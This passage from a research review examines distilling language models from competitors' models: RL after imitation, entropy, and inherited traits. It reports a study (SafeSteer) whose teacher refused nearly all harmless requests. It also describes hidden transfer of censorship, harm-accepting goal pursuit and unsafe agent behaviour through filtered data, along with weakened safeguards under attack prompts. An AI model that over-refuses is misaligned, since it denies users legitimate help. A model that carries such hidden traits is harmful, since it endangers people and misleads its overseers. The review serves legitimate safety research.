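| Reply redirects the model to another tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Tools must run in reverse order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Refusals after a fatal error (%) | 12.2 | 0.2 | 99.6 |

The untrained model lost less partly because it scored lower to begin with. The repair would probably work less well in practice, because some of the disturbed examples closely resembled the tests. The result still matters for the theory, because DAgger teaches recovery by putting the learner in difficult situations, but a fixed set of examples can also teach it if someone adds disturbances to them. Full reasoning traces already do some of this, since they show the teacher making and correcting mistakes.

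Varied training also matters for RL. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that RL-trained agents generalise well to new tasks within one environment, and that training across several environments substantially improves generalisation.

There is less evidence about distilled models on long tasks outside their training. Luo and colleagues trained a student model that learned by asking DeepSeek's model for advice. They report that the student also improved on the parts of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro V2 that need no network connection, though it had not trained on either benchmark and had no adviser during the tests. But its training combined distillation with RL, so either may have caused the improvement.

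### What remains of the objection to outside teachers

Most of these failures don't depend on another developer's model. Chu's SFT model memorised an expert's optimal answers, and Ren's got worse when trained on solutions written by people. Ordinary web text can do similar damage. In *Beyond Passive Imitation*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small base models on the same billion tokens of mathematical text. The Llama model improved on two mathematics tests, while the Qwen model got substantially worse. The team then had the Qwen model write its own continuations of passages from that text, with a teacher scoring the tokens, and the model's scores rose above their starting level. This gives some support to on-policy distillation, but the teacher may explain part of the improvement, since only the successful version had one.

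The weakness therefore comes from training on fixed examples, especially narrow ones, no matter who wrote them. Microsoft took the same risk when it merged its specialists with SFT, although it then added a short round of RL.

These remedies are still harder to use when the teacher is another developer's closed model. DAgger needs an expert that will respond to whatever situation the learner gets into, and a competitor can cut off access. On-policy distillation normally uses the teacher's token scores, which a closed competitor doesn't supply.

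A rough version of DAgger requires only text from the teacher. The student begins a response, the teacher continues it, and the student trains on the continuation. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind raised the student's average score by only about two points. When the student skipped a first stage of SFT on the teacher's responses, an adversarial method lowered its average by about 30 points, to 15.5%. The student then failed every shopping task, though it had completed 77.3% of them before training. Luo and colleagues' own method did far better than either, so large gains are possible with text-only access, but the simpler methods are unreliable.

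Closed developers also withhold the reasoning traces that seem to help students generalise. The row without traces in Ren's table shows roughly what a student gains from such a teacher. Examples without traces added 3 points on code and 4 on science, compared with 18 and 19 for examples with full traces. The student still improved on subjects it hadn't trained on, so even this restricted imitation did not make it fail there, but it gained much less than it would have from an open-weight teacher.

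## Whether distilled models can keep improving through reinforcement learning

The fourth premise behind Microsoft's argument is that a distilled model stops improving under RL sooner than one trained without a teacher. Whether a developer can use RL to repair the gaps that imitation leaves depends on whether this premise is true.

### Why imitation could leave RL little to work with

RL learns from differences between a model's attempts at the same problem. A model that always tries the same thing therefore gives it nothing to learn from. The usual measure of variety is entropy. If a model gives each option a the probability p(a), its entropy is:

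H = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

Suppose a hard problem allows three opening moves, and only the third leads to the right answer. A varied model gives the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.90 nats. A narrow model, which has heavily imitated a teacher that strongly favors the first move, gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, an entropy of 0.11 nats. In 16 attempts, the varied model has an 81% chance of trying the third move at least once, compared with 8% for the narrow model. Microsoft dropped any problem on which all 16 trial attempts failed, so the narrow model would usually not get to train on this problem.

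Researchers average the entropy of the next-token probabilities over all the text a model writes. The averages are low because most tokens are nearly certain. Microsoft aimed for an average of 0.3 during reinforcement learning.

SFT can push entropy down because each example shows only one continuation. As Shen (2026) points out in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, the loss on a single trace is lowest when the model gives every token in it a probability of 1, which means zero entropy. Training on many different traces instead pulls the model towards the teacher's whole range of choices. Entropy should therefore fall most when a developer repeats a small set of traces many times. Matching a teacher's full probabilities avoids the problem in principle, but *H²SD* (2026) describes self-distillation runs in which overly aggressive matching made entropy collapse while accuracy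 stalled or fell.

Imitation can also raise entropy. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on DeepSeek-R1's answers to 46,000 problems, and the model's entropy rose from 0.15 to 0.31. The team still regards SFT as a threat to exploration, because entropy fell quickly as training went on. But when a base model is narrow to begin with, an outside teacher may add variety.

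### What Microsoft learned from copying its own models

The nearest evidence in Microsoft's technical report comes from self-distillation, where too many traces, or too little variety among them, could harm the RL that followed. Traces from several strong versions of the teacher worked better than traces from the last one alone, which Microsoft AI suggests is because they were more varied. Traces from very early versions did harm that took many RL steps to undo. For a given number of tokens, including more problems worked better than including more traces per problem, and choosing traces at random worked better than choosing the shortest. The company also used a fairly high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. This raised entropy and improved the subsequent RL.

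Because the teachers were Microsoft's own models, these findings give no reason to think that a competitor's traces would do more damage. They also count against the strongest version of the premise. Microsoft used self-distillation, a form of imitation, several times during the long science and mathematics run that it contrasts with imitation. It did so partly to move to newer base models, and RL kept improving the result.

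### RL on students of DeepSeek-R1

Researchers at NVIDIA have run RL on models that learned to reason from another developer's model. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started from two of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained its own student on 2.2 million R1 responses and then applied the same RL recipe. The table shows scores before and after RL.

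| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student, 7 billion parameters | 55.5 → 69.0 | 39.0 → 53.6 | 37.6 → 51.8 |
| DeepSeek's student, 14 billion parameters | 69.7 → 78.6 | 50.2 → 67.4 | 53.1 → 61.1 |
| NVIDIA's student, 7 billion parameters | 62.0 → 72.6 | 48.4 → 64.8 | 48.8 → 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher), 671 billion parameters | 79.8 | 70.0 | 65.9 |

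After large gains from RL, the 14-billion-parameter student outscored DeepSeek's 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter distilled models on all three tests and came within five points of R1.

Chen and colleagues initially capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and the smaller student got worse at first, taking 1,000 to 2,000 RL steps to return to its starting level. When they doubled the cap, its AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps. Liu and colleagues suspect that R1's traces are too long and complex for a small model to reproduce well, and that this early phase taught the student to reason more concisely. When they skipped it, the student's AIME 2025 score levelled off at 51.8% in the next phase, compared with 56.7% when they included it. Imitation therefore probably left a habit that hindered RL, but RL could remove it.

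The RL method itself can also destroy variety. When Chen and colleagues updated the model two or four times on each batch of attempts, entropy collapsed after about 100 steps. It did not collapse with one update per batch, even though the student had learned from the same teacher. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in Qwen3-8B. A first round of RL, using the standard form of the method that Microsoft adapted, left the model with little entropy, so it explored poorly in a second round. A developer with no teacher runs this risk too, which is why Microsoft controlled entropy throughout its own runs.

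NVIDIA's results show that a distilled model can keep improving through a long RL run. They don't show whether it stops improving sooner than an undistilled model would, because neither team put the original base model through the same RL.

### Changing the distillation and repeating the RL

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA came closer to testing the premise by varying how much imitation preceded RL. They built seven sets of R1 responses, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million responses, and ran mathematics RL on students trained on two of the larger sets and on DeepSeek's student. The student trained on the largest set started 6.6 points ahead of their other student on AIME 2024 and finished 1.6 points ahead. It also kept a substantial lead over DeepSeek's student on AIME 2025. Its progress leveled off in the last phase of mathematics RL, which is consistent with the premise about heavy imitation,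 but by then it had already reached a higher score than the others.

They also found that sampling the student's attempts at a higher temperature could restore some of the missing variety. At a temperature of 0.6, the student's entropy stayed below 0.2 during RL and its AIME 2025 score reached 52.4%. At 0.85, entropy rose from 0.26 to 0.38 and the score reached 56.8%. Their rule of thumb is to keep temperature-adjusted entropy near 0.3, close to Microsoft's target.

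The best evidence for the premise comes from *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), for which Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by RL. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen3 base model on NVIDIA's collection of R1 responses. The more often they repeated the same examples, the worse the model did after RL, even though its scores just after SFT were far above the base model's. They report that in some cases RL on the base model gave substantially better results than RL on a fine-tuned copy.

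This is the pattern Microsoft warned about, a fast start followed by a lower finish, but it depended on the base model and on repetition. Adding new examples, rather than repeating old ones, left the Qwen3 model's final score about the same. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, more examples raised the score both before and after RL, while repetition stopped helping the final score after two passes. A newer base model that already reasons fairly well probably gains less from a teacher, so those gains are less likely to make up for any loss of variety.

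Several of Microsoft's findings about its own traces also hold for R1's. Kang and colleagues found that training on only the shortest examples gave quick gains in SFT but a lower score after RL. Liu and colleagues estimated, from only seven datasets, that adding prompts helped SFT almost twice as much as adding responses per prompt. The same precautions seem to apply whether a developer distills from its own model or another developer's.

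Studies from 2026 have mixed findings on how much it matters that a model's outputs stay varied after the first stage. Wang, Gu and colleagues changed SFT so that the model also trained towards a flattened version of its own predictions, with more flattening where it was already uncertain. Their model scored 2.5 points higher than one trained with ordinary SFT before RL, and 5.0 points higher after 500 RL steps. Both models had learned from R1, so the better result came from gentler imitation rather than from avoiding imitation. Simply rewarding high entropy during SFT didn't work, because it also made the model less certain of facts and numbers.

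Shen found no such benefit. He compared SFT with on-policy distillation as preparation for RL, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solves geometry problems from images. The on-policy student began RL with five to eight times as much entropy as the two SFT students. Before RL, it solved 74.4% of the problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 69.2% and 72.4% for the SFT students. Despite this difference in entropy, after RL all three were within about a point of one another on this measure, and their ordinary accuracy was between 53.1% and 53.8%. The experiment was small, and the on-policy student had trained on all 2,101 problems, while the SFT students had trained on only the 807 that the teacher could solve.

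High entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration, since a model can vary its wording without trying a new approach. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), which trained agents for command-line work, the model with the most entropy after RL solved fewer tasks than a model with less. *ExpRL* (2026) found that self-distillation kept entropy high but was worse preparation for later RL than an exploratory RL stage.

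A better score before RL also doesn't reliably predict a better score afterwards. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the strongest model after SFT generally stayed ahead through RL. In *PriFT* (2026), a method that initially beat ordinary SFT gained less from RL, apparently because the model had concentrated on fewer ways of solving each problem. Kang and colleagues found that a model's score just after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in its score after RL in one set of runs. The number of problems the model could solve at least once in many attempts was a better predictor. A developer worried about imitation could measure that number before paying for RL.

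### Whether a student must stay below its teacher

Narrowing is a practical problem that better training might fix. The ceiling argument is meant to hold however well the developer trains the student:

1. The best possible result of distillation is an exact copy of the teacher.
2. A real student copies imperfectly, so it ends up worse than the teacher.
3. Later training can't lift the student above the teacher.

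The first step is true only if the developer trains the student on everything the teacher writes. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set on 60% of its attempts, and the developer keeps only the correct responses. A student that copied those perfectly would solve every problem every time. But filtering can't supply a solution that the teacher never finds. Shen's SFT students learned nothing from 1,294 of the 2,101 geometry problems, because the 72-billion-parameter teacher had failed all four attempts at each.

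Imperfect copying can help a student where the teacher is wrong and the student's base model was right. But a student much smaller than its teacher will usually score lower after imitation alone, as the students in NVIDIA's table did.

RL changes this because it rewards the model for solving the task, whether or not the teacher would have solved it the same way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1. It then applied RL in stages for human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair.

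| Test | Student after SFT | Student after RL | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium problems | 7.0 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 24.3 | 41.7 | 38.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |

After SFT, the student matched its teacher on one of these tests and trailed on the others. After RL, it led on three, although the teacher had almost 50 times as many parameters. The lead on LiveCodeBench v6 is small, and NVIDIA took the teacher's scores from DeepSeek where it could, so the test conditions may have differed. But the student also scored five points higher than the teacher on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. So even if imitation alone can take a student only so far, RL may take it further.

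The student remained well behind in science and software repair. Its small size may explain much of the science gap, since science questions require a lot of stored knowledge and this RL added little. NVIDIA evidently considers distillation and RL compatible. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on-policy distillation comes in the middle of the RL sequence, with four more RL stages after it.

### Whether RL adds abilities or only makes them reliable

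What a model could do when RL began may still limit how far RL can improve it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for such a limit using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the chance per attempt from 1% to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%.

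Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL did better than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In the team's own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The base models were also already fairly likely to produce the reasoning that the RL models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes existing abilities more reliable and adds no new ones.

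Lost entropy explained only part of the decline. When the team raised an RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the RL model improved slightly but still fell behind the base model at large k.

This result gives little support to Microsoft's premise. One of the RL models, DeepCoder-14B, started from a student of R1, but most of the others had no such teacher and showed the same pattern. If Yue and colleagues are right, the starting model limits RL whether or not it was distilled. They also found that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved more problems than its base model at both small and large k, so distillation had expanded what the model could do. On this view, learning from a teacher raises the limit on what later RL can achieve, which is the opposite of Microsoft's worry.

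NVIDIA's results are evidence against the conclusion that RL adds nothing. Chen and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter RL model and the distilled student it was trained from up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in LiveCodeBench v6. The RL model stayed about ten points ahead however many attempts they were given. It also solved 23 LiveCodeBench problems that the student had failed in 64 attempts. Guessing can't easily explain this, because a program has to pass a set of tests, whereas an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000.

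Yue and colleagues had seen no such expansion in DeepCoder, another coding model that learned from R1. Faulty rewards may be the reason. Chen and colleagues found that the tests in DeepCoder's training set let some incorrect programs pass. When they added unfiltered problems from similar sources to their own RL training, accuracy dropped suddenly partway through the run.

Results also depend on what happened before RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) ran RL on partly pre-trained models, with and without SFT first. SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and the RL that followed lowered it slightly. RL without SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32. This fits the idea that, after imitation, RL sharpens a model's existing abilities instead of widening them. It doesn't show that skipping SFT gave a better final model, because SFT may already have produced the gains that RL would otherwise have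 made.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the disagreement arises because researchers start from models with different abilities. If a model already solves a problem occasionally, RL makes it succeed more often. If it has all the component skills but almost never combines them, RL can teach it to do so, provided that some attempts succeed. Qu cites an experiment in which models learned two functions separately and RL then taught them to apply one to the result of the other. If a component skill is missing, the model probably needs further training on examples, which could come from a teacher model, before RL can help.

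Qu tested part of this on three small models. Some of them could perform every component reliably but still failed to improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution for RL to reward. A modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the components fixed this, and RL then brought large gains. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that RL worked much better after enough SFT, and that further SFT did not make it less effective.

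In such cases, imitation allows RL to start. DeepSeek's first attempts at RL barely improved its models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, perhaps for lack of imitation. Microsoft's much larger model could already solve enough problems within 16 attempts to begin learning without a teacher.

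## Steerability and the traits a student takes from its teacher

A distilled model could keep improving under RL and still have its teacher's habits. Microsoft AI's remaining premise is that the student stays tied to the teacher's design choices and so lacks steerability. The company seems to use that word in two ways. In the announcement, it calls steerability essential for "real world usage", which suggests it means how well a model does what users ask. In the technical report, it says a long RL run needs steerability, which suggests it means how well developers can change a model by training it. A model can have one kind without the other. For example, it might follow every request about format and tone yet keep a habit that its developer has repeatedly tried to train away.

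### Following a user's instructions

Microsoft AI compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three public tests of instruction following.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 69 | 50 |
| AdvancedIF | 85 | 86 |
| MultiChallenge | 53 | 57 |

MAI-Thinking-1 scores much higher than Sonnet on IFBench, which sets unusual constraints that software can check, and slightly lower on the other two tests. Microsoft AI ran Sonnet on its own test suite, at maximum reasoning effort, because not every developer publishes scores for these tests. The professional raters who compared the two models' answers also rated instruction following separately, and the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

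We can't tell from these scores how avoiding distillation affected MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI doesn't suggest that Sonnet learned from another company's model, so Sonnet isn't a known example of a distilled model. The two models also had different amounts of instruction-following training. Microsoft built its data for this around a list of constraint types, and targeted training can change these scores a lot. RL took NVIDIA's student of DeepSeek-R1 from well behind its teacher on IFBench to slightly ahead, so at least on this test, the student became easier to direct than its teacher.

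A model trained only by imitation can be hard to direct, as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 was over several turns of conversation. The student seems to have lacked a skill that was missing from its training examples, which is different from being tied to its teacher by a trait it acquired from R1 and couldn't lose.

### Habits that appear in the text

Style is the easiest trait for a student to acquire, because every training example contains it. The ChatGPT imitators of 2023 learned to write lists almost exactly as often as ChatGPT did. A student can also learn to identify itself as its teacher. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, gives an example from one of R1's distilled students. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the student wrote in its reasoning trace that it was DeepSeek-R1, an assistant made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then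 refused to answer.

That refusal was a rare case. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, usually by skipping its reasoning and giving a stock answer favourable to China. The set excluded any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe. The six models DeepSeek distilled from R1 acquired its mathematical ability but censored only between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions, or about 15 to 30 each.

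The team then tried to transfer the censorship on purpose. They added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. With 10 added answers, the model censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, the figure was 95.5%. The model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 84.6% to 81.2%, so a developer watching the benchmarks might not have noticed. The censorship also spread to other political topics. R1's slant therefore transfers easily even when only a few examples contain it, and DeepSeek's 800,000 examples presumably contained very little of it.

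CTGT, a company that sells AI models to businesses, reached a similar result with a newer teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They tested for censorship with pairs of similar questions in which only one question was sensitive in China. One pair asked about the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 (open) to 100 (censored).

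On 76 pairs about politics, the teacher scored 45.5 points higher on the sensitive question than on its counterpart. The gap was 0.4 points for the original GPT-OSS model and −1.4 for the one trained on DeepSeek's text. Another 76 pairs covered economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.0 points, while the gaps for the original model and its two distilled versions were between 2.6 and 3.9.

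CTGT has a commercial interest in telling American customers that such models are safe, though it published its questions, code and models for others to check. The training data is a bigger limitation, because financial reasoning problems give a teacher little to censor. The Taiwan experiment suggests that a broader set of DeepSeek's answers could have had a different effect. The student may also have learned little of anything from DeepSeek, since a version trained on its own corrected text did equally well at finance.

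### Subliminal learning

In these experiments a developer could find the unwanted examples by reading the data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data that contains no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
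2. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that the student often shared the teacher's preference in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Nief and colleagues' version with the Qwen model, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after it was trained on 10,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves.

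The effect largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, and a little algebra shows why. Let the teacher start from parameters θ₀ and move a small distance d in a training step that strengthens the trait. On any input, its raw outputs change by about Jd, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. Suppose a student also starts from θ₀ and takes one small step, of size η, towards the teacher's outputs. If its loss is the squared difference, the step is ηJᵀJd. The overlap between the two models' movements is:

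d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) summarises a proof by Cloud and colleagues that a small enough imitation step can't make the student worse by the teacher's own loss if both start from the same model. Whether the input is a question about cats or a list of numbers, the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or gains nothing from the step. If the student starts from a different base model, its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues conjectured that transfer between different models would fail.

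*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete account. An instruction such as "You love cats" acts roughly like a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, added to the model's internal activity. The vector makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained to copy those written numbers learns a similar vector, so it comes to favour cats too. The same preference has different side effects in another model. Steering a model called OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

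The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, and not when they trained all the parameters. It mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differed between training and testing. With the Qwen prompt in training and none in the test, the figure for wolves was 12.9%.

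On this evidence, subliminal learning is a bigger concern for distillation within a company than for distillation from a competitor. Microsoft's three specialists started from the same mid-trained model, and self-distillation generally involves closely related models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* follows a trait down a chain of students that each started from the same Qwen model. An internal measure of the trait fell so slowly that, by extrapolation, it would still be at about half the original teacher's level in the thirtieth generation. A developer using a competitor's model usually has a different base model, but the same concern applies if both companies built on the same open-weight model.

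### Hidden traits from a different model

Later experiments suggest that using a different base model for the student gives less protection against inherited traits than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still found much weaker transfer when teacher and student had different base models than when they shared one. But *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that more data could partly make up for the mismatch.

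In one experiment, researchers told a Qwen model that it was Qwen, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral, had it write text on unrelated topics, and removed every mention of the assigned name. They then trained a Gemma model, made by Google, on the text. With 20,000 examples, only the Qwen identity became the student's top choice. With 50,000, Llama and Mistral did too, and with 100,000 all five did. One Gemma student ranked GPT first, although no GPT model had taught it. A model that claims to be ChatGPT may therefore have learned to do so from something other than ChatGPT.

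*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary third-party distillation. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harming people when doing so helped reach a goal and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered the same science and general reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller students on only the correct answers. They tested the students on scenarios in which an AI system running an operation has to choose between its objective and human safety. The table shows how often each model chose the safer option.

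| Model | From the harm-accepting teacher (%) | From the harm-avoiding teacher (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 24.9 | 56.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B students | 28.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, differing tokens left out | 31.7 | 51.3 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, differing tokens left out | 36.8 | 46.3 | 9.5 |

Granite is an IBM model unrelated to Qwen, yet its students reproduced three-quarters of the gap between their teachers. The last two rows come from a search for the cause. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the gap but didn't close it. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect either, and sometimes added the rewriter's slant.

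The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and the Granite students trained on those teachers hardly differed. The teachers' dispositions also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. Tang and Yen deliberately made their teachers differ, so the gap between two commercial models might be smaller.

This seems to conflict with CTGT's result, since both trained students on ordinary reasoning. The difference may be that censorship depends on the topic. DeepSeek's model censors when a question mentions Xinjiang, but not when it is given a finance problem, whereas a general willingness to put goals before safety could influence word choice in any answer. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) supports the point about censorship. Refusals tied to a particular trigger passed only weakly to students trained on the teacher's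 text, and much more strongly to students trained to match its probabilities. In this respect, a closed competitor that returns only text passes on less than an open-weight teacher whose probabilities the student can match.

Filtering isn't a complete defence. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students picked up unsafe behaviour from records of agents at work, even after a filter removed its visible signs. The unsafe teachers wrote very terse plans, but equally terse control teachers didn't have the same effect, so copied style wasn't the cause. The paper raises the possibility that students learn the trait from which examples survive the filter, in which case checking examples individually wouldn't reveal it.

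A model can pass on a trait by selecting data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) discusses a method that keeps the pairs of preferred and rejected answers whose ranking a biased model agrees with most. Students trained on these pairs acquire the bias, even if they come from a different model family. This weakens the case for treating a filter as just a tool, although Microsoft's Qwen filters selected web pages for quality and nobody designed them to favour a trait.

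### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models illicitly distilled from Claude are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. Anthropic treats this loss as a national security risk, but the paper reports no test of whether it occurs. Safeguards are also among the most deliberate design choices a developer makes, so if students usually lose them, students are less tied to their teachers than Microsoft claims.

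Anthropic is probably right about narrow distillation. A million answers about mathematics and code contain few refusals, just as CTGT's finance data contained little censorship. Safeguards that run outside the teacher model, such as filters on incoming requests, can't transfer through its answers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. These attacks failed 80% of the time against the ordinary models and 20% of the time against the distilled ones.

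But training for reasoning can weaken safeguards even when there is no teacher. On another test, Kini and colleagues found that the toxicity score of replies under neutral instructions was 17.7% for the ordinary models, 31.4% for models trained with RL and 41.9% for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Microsoft's approach would have carried some of the same risk if the company hadn't trained for safety separately.

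A developer that wants a teacher's safeguards can copy them. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher that researchers had pushed so far towards safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student learned to refuse dangerous requests without picking up the teacher's excess caution. Whether a student keeps its teacher's safeguards therefore depends heavily on what its developer chooses to copy.

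Developers can use a teacher to give a student behaviour that the teacher doesn't have. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. If so, DeepSeek's models got their political slant from DeepSeek's instructions, although the text came from an American model.

### Errors and memorised text

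Copying a teacher's mistakes seems to matter less than one might expect, at least in reasoning. Keeping failed attempts in its self-distillation data made Microsoft's results only slightly worse. But in 2023, training a student to imitate ChatGPT broadly made it worse at factual questions. The student had learned to answer as confidently as ChatGPT on subjects where it had less knowledge, so most of the extra errors were its own rather than copies of ChatGPT's.

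A teacher's training data can also reach the student. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 exactly. A 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 1,955 passages that a small model trained in the usual way had not. A student of the same size as the small model, trained to match the large model's probabilities, had memorised only 18 of them, or 0.9%. Overall, the student memorised less than half as much as the small model trained without a teacher.

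Students trained on the teacher's written text inherited 2.7 times as many of the teacher's memorised passages. This is the method that works with a closed competitor, so the 0.9% figure is too low for that case. Borkar and colleagues also note that in earlier work on translation, students typically inherited what their teachers had memorised. The students in their study trained on the same passages as the teacher, which a competitor's customer couldn't do. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) tested students that had not seen the memorised data and found that a teacher's probabilities can reveal it to them.

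Some of a teacher's output closely resembles its original training examples. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open-weight models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models often produced near-copies of questions and answers from their own fine-tuning data, sometimes with only the numbers changed. A search for matching wording missed at least nine-tenths of the near-copies. Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation is partly indirect training on the teacher's dataset. Their method requires control over the prompt format, so it doesn't apply directly to closed models.

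Benchmarks can leak in the same way. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* reports that a teacher trained on test questions can pass some of that knowledge to a student through unrelated data. The student's developer could then overestimate the model's abilities, even if the developer never used the test questions.

### Training an inherited trait away

Further training can remove traits that a student takes from its teacher. Perplexity, an AI search company, went further than distillation by starting from R1's own parameters. It retrained the model on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. *R1dacted* tested the resulting model, R1-1776, on 10,030 questions and found no censorship on any of them.

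The change may have made the model somewhat less accurate. The team also got the original R1 to answer most of these questions by writing the start of its reasoning for it. They then had two OpenAI models compare 600 of R1's answers with R1-1776's. One rated R1's answers more accurate in 58% of cases, and the other in 62.5%. Still, if a developer can remove such a deliberate design choice from the model that contained it, "fundamentally tied" is too strong a description of a student trained only on that model's answers.

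Traits that nobody has noticed are harder to remove. After distillation, Tang and Yen trained their students to prefer safer responses. This made all of them more careful, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less careful than students of the unmodified one. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples instead made students choose the safer option less often. A developer that didn't know about the teacher's disposition might see the improvement from preference training and stop, rather than doing more of it.

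To prevent a student from picking up a particular trait, Liu, Dong and colleagues built a measure of how far it was drifting towards that trait and added a penalty to the loss whenever it drifted too far. This reduced malicious responses from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss of performance on the student's main task. However, they had to choose the trait in advance, which a developer copying an unfamiliar closed model may be unable to do.

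### What a record of training can explain

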